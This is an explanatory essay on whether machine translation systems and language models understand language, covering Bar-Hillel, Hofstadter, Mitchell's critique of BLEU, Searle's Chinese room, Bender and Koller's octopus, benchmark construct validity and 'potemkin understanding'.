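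Bar-Hillel's colleagues asked why nobody could simply give the machine the missing facts. He called this idea of a universal encyclopedia "utterly chimerical", because people know an unlimited number of facts. Someone who knows that a room has eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten and so on. People infer such facts when they need them, and in 1960 nobody had a serious proposal for a program that could do so.

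The strong form of his prediction has failed. Current language models correctly translate the playpen sentence and many new sentences of the same kind. The new sentences are better evidence, because the playpen example has been in print for over sixty years and a model could have learned the answer. Nobody had to write the encyclopedia by hand, because training on huge amounts of text supplied many of the facts. The experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku worked out the capital of the state containing Dallas suggests that models infer some of the rest.

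Bar-Hillel also made a weaker claim, which has held up better. He admitted that such sentences might be rare, but thought that as long as they occurred at all, a machine would need a human editor to match a qualified translator. The best systems of 2026 still make errors of this type, as with the Czech nurses who hold a men's world record. He didn't foresee that a system could make such errors and still get higher average ratings than professional translators, as some did at WMT in 2025.

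Bar-Hillel also warned against judging progress by counting the words a program has settled, because he expected the remaining words to take many times the effort. Suppose a program settles 16 of the 20 words in a Russian sentence and leaves three possible translations for each of the other four. It has cut tens of thousands of possible versions to 3⁴ = 81, but by his reasoning most of the work remains. BLEU scores can mislead in the same way, because easy words earn as much credit as hard ones.

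### Hofstadter's examples

Douglas Hofstadter, a cognitive scientist and literary translator, tested Google Translate soon after it switched to neural networks. *The Shallowness of Google Translate* (Hofstadter, 2018) begins with a couple who own everything in pairs, including "his car and her car". Google translated this into French as *sa voiture et sa voiture*, which loses the contrast because *sa voiture* can mean either "his car" or "her car". Hofstadter then wrote a French version that made the owners' sexes explicit, and Google translated it into English as "his own car and his own car".

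In a German passage about universities in the 1920s and 1930s, the author remarks that women scholars were out of the question. Google Translate translated this as "scientists did not question anyway". In its translation of a Chinese memoir, a man who supervises graduate students was wrongly described as a graduate student.

Hofstadter concluded that the program processed only strings of words, with no ideas behind them. He expected even a database a million times larger would not help. He also dismissed bar graphs that showed machine translation close to human quality. He pointed out that in the example about the couple, the program got nearly all the words right but did not convey the point.

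That is a good objection to scoring by shared words, but it doesn't rule out measuring such failures. Researchers could include fifty sentences about couples in a challenge set and count how often the translations preserve the contrast.

Hofstadter's explanations of the errors are less certain than the errors themselves. Victor Mair, a specialist in Chinese, replied in *Don't blame Google Translate* (2018) that nobody should expect a machine to match a skilled translator, and that getting the gist is useful. When he ran the Chinese passage, the output differed, but the man still held "the post of graduate student". In the comments, a doctoral student in language processing wrote that Hofstadter was guessing at why particular phrases failed. Another commenter noticed that the German passage had *frage*, which looks like a form of the verb "to ask", where standard spelling would have *Frage*,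 the noun "question". The lower-case spelling may have produced "did not question", but it doesn't explain why the women disappeared.

Hofstadter's sentences are now poor tests because he published them with his translations. *Machine Translate fails on simple sentences* (Davis, 2023) provides a better comparison, using a changing collection of short sentences that Davis had tried on public systems since 2016. In one, mechanics who came to fix a clock and a dishwasher "have stopped working". French uses different verbs for a person who stops work and a machine that breaks down. In March 2023, only Bing Chat, which probably ran on GPT-4, chose the right verb.

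Of the 20 items in that round, Google Translate got 14 wrong, ChatGPT 13 and Bing Chat 10. Bing Chat still used the masculine *ils* for "They gave birth". Davis reports steady improvement over the years. He kept sentences because certain programs got them wrong, so he warns against treating the collection as a benchmark.

### How Hofstadter changed his mind

In August 2022, Hofstadter was still unimpressed. He wrote a paragraph of made-up words that looked like Swedish and gave it to Google Translate, DeepL and Baidu. *Wacky Jabber*, his essay for the magazine Inference, reports that all three produced solemn English nonsense, each version different from the others. He took this as proof that the programs had no understanding.

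A human translator would have pointed out that the text was meaningless, and the programs did not. The differences between their translations are weaker evidence, because the paragraph had no correct translation. Their translations matched on one word, *gnålfritt*, which all three translated as free of whining. *Gnål* is a real Swedish word for nagging.

Less than a year later, his view was very different. In a 2023 podcast interview, Amy Jo Kim's *Doug Hofstadter*, he rejected the opinion that everything ChatGPT produces is inherently meaningless. He said symbols have meaning when they track things in the real world consistently over a long time, and that current systems did this "a great deal". He felt he had to start attributing meaning to their words, and therefore some ideas and thinking to the systems. He listed better translation among the developments that had made his core beliefs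 collapse.

Hofstadter was still wary in July 2023, when The Decoder's *Douglas Hofstadter thinks GPT-4 may undermine the nature of truth* quoted his warning against trusting systems that had never had an experience "outside of text". His warning is compatible with the view that such systems can mean something, since a speaker can mean something and still be unreliable.

Hofstadter had never held that machines were inherently incapable of understanding. In 2018, he called the claim that silicon is the wrong material for it "facile nonsense". He had based his argument on machines' failures, so he was consistent in reconsidering when those failures became rarer. His change of mind shows how a leading critic weighed the new evidence, but it doesn't add to that evidence.

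### Mitchell on BLEU

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and former doctoral student of Hofstadter, discusses BLEU in her 2019 book *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans*. She says it tends to overrate bad translations. Several translation researchers told her they knew it was flawed but used it because no other automatic method worked better overall. She is also sceptical of Google's and Microsoft's claims that their systems were near human level. Those claims relied on average ratings of isolated sentences from carefully written texts.

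Mitchell ran her own test with a short story in which a man orders a hamburger rare, gets it burned, sarcastically tells the waitress that it is great, and storms out without paying the bill. She put the story through Google Translate into French, Italian and Chinese and asked bilingual people to translate the results back. The errors included wrong senses of "rare" and "bill", although the restaurant setting makes the intended meanings clear to a human reader.

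Mitchell complains that BLEU overrates bad translations, but it also underrates good ones. Her objection to judging systems on isolated sentences has held up well, and later ratings of Microsoft's output on whole articles supported it. Translation has improved greatly since her book, but unlike Hofstadter, she has not changed her mind. Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026) describes her as still believing that AI doesn't think or reason as people do, and as looking for better ways to measure what it does.

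### The Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle argued in 1980 that even perfect output would not show understanding. He imagined himself locked in a room while people pass in a story and some questions in Chinese, which he can't read. A rulebook in English tells him which Chinese symbols to pass back for the ones he receives. He follows it so well that people outside take the answers for a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program does nothing that he isn't doing, and that running a program therefore can't be enough for understanding. The same argument applies if the symbols he passes out are a French translation and he doesn't know French either.

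According to the systems reply, the whole system of man, rulebook and notes understands Chinese, and Searle is only one part of it, like a single component of a computer. Searle answered that he could memorise the rulebook and do all the work in his head. He would then be the whole system, and he still wouldn't know that the Chinese word for "hamburger" refers to hamburgers.

Defenders of the systems reply can say that the man's head would then contain two sets of abilities, his own and the ones the rules produce, and that his ignorance of Chinese is evidence only about the first. Searle replied that the only reason to believe in a second understander is that the answers are good, which assumes what is in dispute. He has a point, and the systems reply doesn't prove that the room understands, but it does show that we can't infer from the man's ignorance that the room doesn't understand.

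Searle's argument does not imply that a system without understanding would make errors. A system could score 100 on BLEU, satisfy every professional linguist and pass every test of its internal states, and he would still deny that its program made it understand. BLEU is irrelevant to the question if he is right, and even if he is wrong, we still need some reason to think that BLEU in particular is a good sign of understanding.

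### The octopus

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made a related argument about language models in 2020. They define form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate with them:

M ⊆ E × I

Bender and Koller define understanding an expression as recovering the communicative intent that goes with it. These intents concern things outside language. The training data of a text-only model contains expressions but no intents, so Bender and Koller conclude that the model can't learn the relation between them.

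They illustrate this with two people, A and B, stranded on separate islands and linked by an underwater telegraph cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it learns the patterns in the messages so well that it can predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and takes B's place. It handles small talk well. When A describes a new catapult for coconuts, the octopus can reply plausibly with vague praise. But when a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, the octopus can't help, because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

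Current language models give sensible advice about bears. This doesn't directly refute the thought experiment, because their training text contains far more about bears and weapons than two islanders' chat would. But it does weaken the thought experiment as a prediction of what models trained on text can't do. It leaves open the claim that their useful answers carry no meaning for the model.

One reply is that meaning may not need the link to things outside language that Bender and Koller require. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a word's meaning lies largely in its relations to other concepts. Postage stamps would still be stamps if they were made of clear glass, were too small to see or existed only online. They are stamps because people pay for them and attach them to letters to get the letters delivered. A model can learn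 such relations from text.

This position, known as conceptual role theory, has critics. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) maintains that even "and" has no meaning when a model produces it, although "and" refers to nothing and so seems the easiest case for the theory. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) argues that conceptual roles need an anchor too, since people's use of "cat" depends partly on recognising cats when they see them. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) adds that the theory traditionally requires sensitivity to what follows from what. Researchers can test for this sensitivity, and translation networks did badly when tested in 2018.

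Another reply is that words must refer to things, but each speaker need not have had contact with those things. People can refer to the mathematician Peano without having met him, because they belong to a community that has passed the name down. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a proposal by Mandelkern and Linzen that models trained on a community's texts may be able to refer to things in the same way. However, a person who picks up the name "Peano" has already connected many other words with things they have seen and touched. It is unclear whether a system that has made no such connections can rely on the community for what all of its words refer to.

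### Parallel texts, images and feedback

Bender and Koller's conclusion applies to systems trained on form alone, and they accept that other kinds of data might supply some meaning. Translation systems have been trained on other kinds of data in varying amounts.

Parallel texts add the least. If the octopus could also tap a cable carrying Spanish versions of the messages, it would learn that *coco* goes with "coconut" but would be no closer to knowing what either word refers to. The translations could still help it distinguish word senses. If French translators sometimes write *stylo* for "pen" and sometimes *parc*, then "pen" has at least two senses, and the contexts show when each applies.

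Images link a system to things outside language, and a photograph of a toy box in a playpen also shows their relative sizes. Searle considered a robot with cameras and replied that the cameras would only pass more symbols into the room. Anyone who accepts that reply will not be persuaded that systems that use video, such as some at WMT in 2026, understand language. But such systems no longer fit Bender and Koller's description of a model trained only on form.

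What a model can learn from feedback depends on what people or programs check. A reward for matching a reference translation adds only more text. The words would be tied to results in the world if the reward depended on whether someone following the translated instructions managed to build the catapult. Researchers could train similar models with and without this second kind of feedback and compare them on new sentences like Bar-Hillel's. That would show how much the feedback helps with inference, whatever one thinks about meaning.

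### Whether a test measures what people say it measures

Psychologists developed the idea of construct validity for tests of things they can't observe directly, such as personality. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines it as how well a score supports claims about the construct, the thing it is supposed to measure. Someone who cites BLEU as evidence of understanding treats translating a test set as the task, n-gram overlap as the measure and understanding as the construct.

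BLEU's inventors never made that claim for it. As a measure of understanding, it does badly on the usual checks:

| Check | What it asks | Result for BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Content validity | Does the test cover the important parts of the ability? | News text mixes sentences that need inference with many that don't, and BLEU doesn't score them separately |
| Convergent validity | Does the score rise along with other tests of the ability? | One system gained 21 points over another on a challenge set and only 0.4 on BLEU |
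| Discriminant validity | Does the score stay the same when only unrelated things change? | The same French output scored 41.6 with one reference and 81.5 with ten |

Translation quality is itself hard to define. Downie and Moorkens (2026) object in *What do the metrics mean?* that scores like BLEU measure closeness to an earlier translation and ignore the new one's purpose. They also describe a study of a philosophy conference with live interpreters, in which everyone interviewed said that fidelity to the speaker's meaning mattered most, but no two agreed on what that was.

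Other benchmarks have weaknesses like BLEU's. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% presented evidence that the benchmark was valid, 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. These percentages are somewhat uncertain, because a second reviewer agreed only moderately with the first on a sample of papers.

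Bean and colleagues use GSM8K as their worked example, a set of school mathematics problems that researchers have used to study reasoning. Solving the problems also takes reading and arithmetic, and models did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because the originals had leaked into their training data. The team considers GSM8K a generally valid test of school mathematics, but wants more explanation of how far its results extend to logical reasoning. BLEU also works reasonably well for a narrow purpose, and claims about understanding go far beyond that purpose.

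### Potemkin understanding

A test that works for people may not work for machines. An exam contains only a few of the questions an examiner could ask about a subject. It works because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways, and a good exam reveals most of them. A student who thinks the lines of a haiku have 5, 8 and 5 syllables will make the same mistake in every haiku.

Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, turn this into a formal argument. An interpretation of a concept is a function f that labels each possible example or definition as valid (1) or invalid (0), and f* is the correct one. Let F_h be the set of interpretations that people might have. A keystone is a smallest set of questions S such that

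if f is in F_h and f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, then f = f*

The only human interpretation of a concept that gets every keystone question right is the correct one. If models can interpret the concept in ways that humans don't, that guarantee no longer holds, and a model may answer every keystone question correctly but still have the concept wrong. "Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" calls this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

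"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as "slant rhyme" and "sunk cost fallacy". The definitions were right 94.2% of the time. When the models had defined a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples of it. For judging whether something was an example, the reported failure rate is 55%, but on a scale where guessing scores 100%, so the models got about 28% of those questions wrong.

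A person who can explain a rhyme scheme can normally write a rhyme, so failures like these are surprising. But the team didn't measure how often people who give a correct definition fail the same tasks. They relied on examples of mistakes that they thought such people wouldn't make. The missing comparison matters most for the psychological questions, where models had to say whether posts from an online forum showed a particular bias, because someone could define the bias perfectly and still disagree with the experts about a post. The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their failure rates may be much lower now.

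Whatever those rates are, equal ratings are weaker evidence of understanding for a system than for a person. People who don't understand a text rarely translate it well, so we assume that a human translator who produces a good page understood it. A system might produce an equally good page and misunderstand the text in ways no person would. The Czech nurses are a possible example, since a human translator who had just written "men's" would probably notice the clash. BLEU scores are weaker evidence than ratings, because nobody uses them to decide whether a person has understood a text.

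### The only evidence we have for anyone

We can't inspect understanding directly in machines or in other people. We judge whether people understand by what they say and do. Alan Turing made this point in 1950, when he noted that we normally follow a polite convention that everyone thinks. On this view, a system that translates a text, answers questions about it, explains its jokes and corrects its own mistakes when asked has given the same evidence of understanding that a person would, and it would be a double standard to demand more from a machine.

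Searle replied to this objection that his argument was about what we attribute to people when we say they understand, not about how we know that they do. A more practical answer is that we have evidence about people beyond their performance. They have brains like ours and learned words in much the same way, so a few good answers justify a broad conclusion. We know less about how a language model's abilities fit together, so we need more answers, of more varied kinds, though it is possible to meet that standard.

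Masley (2026) argues in *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand* that thinking and understanding depend mostly on how information flows through a mind, and that current models can reproduce what is needed. Masley does not claim that the models have experiences. BLEU scores offer little support for this view, because the argument depends on a wide range of abilities and BLEU measures one narrow kind of success.

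### What evidence could settle

If two people agree about every translation a system will ever produce and about everything that happens inside it, but still disagree about whether it understands, no experiment will settle their disagreement.

Evidence could have settled the dispute between Bar-Hillel and his opponents. It could also settle whether more training data reduces errors like those Hofstadter found, whether models trained with images make better inferences about size and position, and whether models misunderstand in ways that people don't. *Agentic Large Language Models* cites Ellie Pavlick's view that even the dispute about meaning is partly empirical, because researchers can check whether a model's internal states have the structure that contact with the world is supposed to provide.

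Test results would not settle the disagreement between Searle and the defenders of the systems reply. Nor would they settle the dispute over *Asymmetric Communication* (2026), which holds that meaning exists only on the human side of a conversation because of what taking part in one requires, whatever the technology can do. *Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that critics who demand "grounded meaning" are applying the standards of their own theories. That may be true, but a definition of meaning that requires only relations between words is also part of a theory. Experiments can test the part of Bender and Koller's argument about what the octopus can do, but not the part about whether its words mean anything.

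In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. Some of those who disagreed may have expected such models to keep failing at certain tasks, while others may have thought that no performance would count as evidence of understanding. Better systems should have changed the minds of only the first group.

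People who disagree about what "understanding" means can still agree on what they expect a system to do. Someone who claims that a system understands medical leaflets can say whether it will notice that a dose is ten times too high, or that a leaflet for children refers to the patient's pregnancy. Others can then check that prediction, whether or not they would call the ability understanding.
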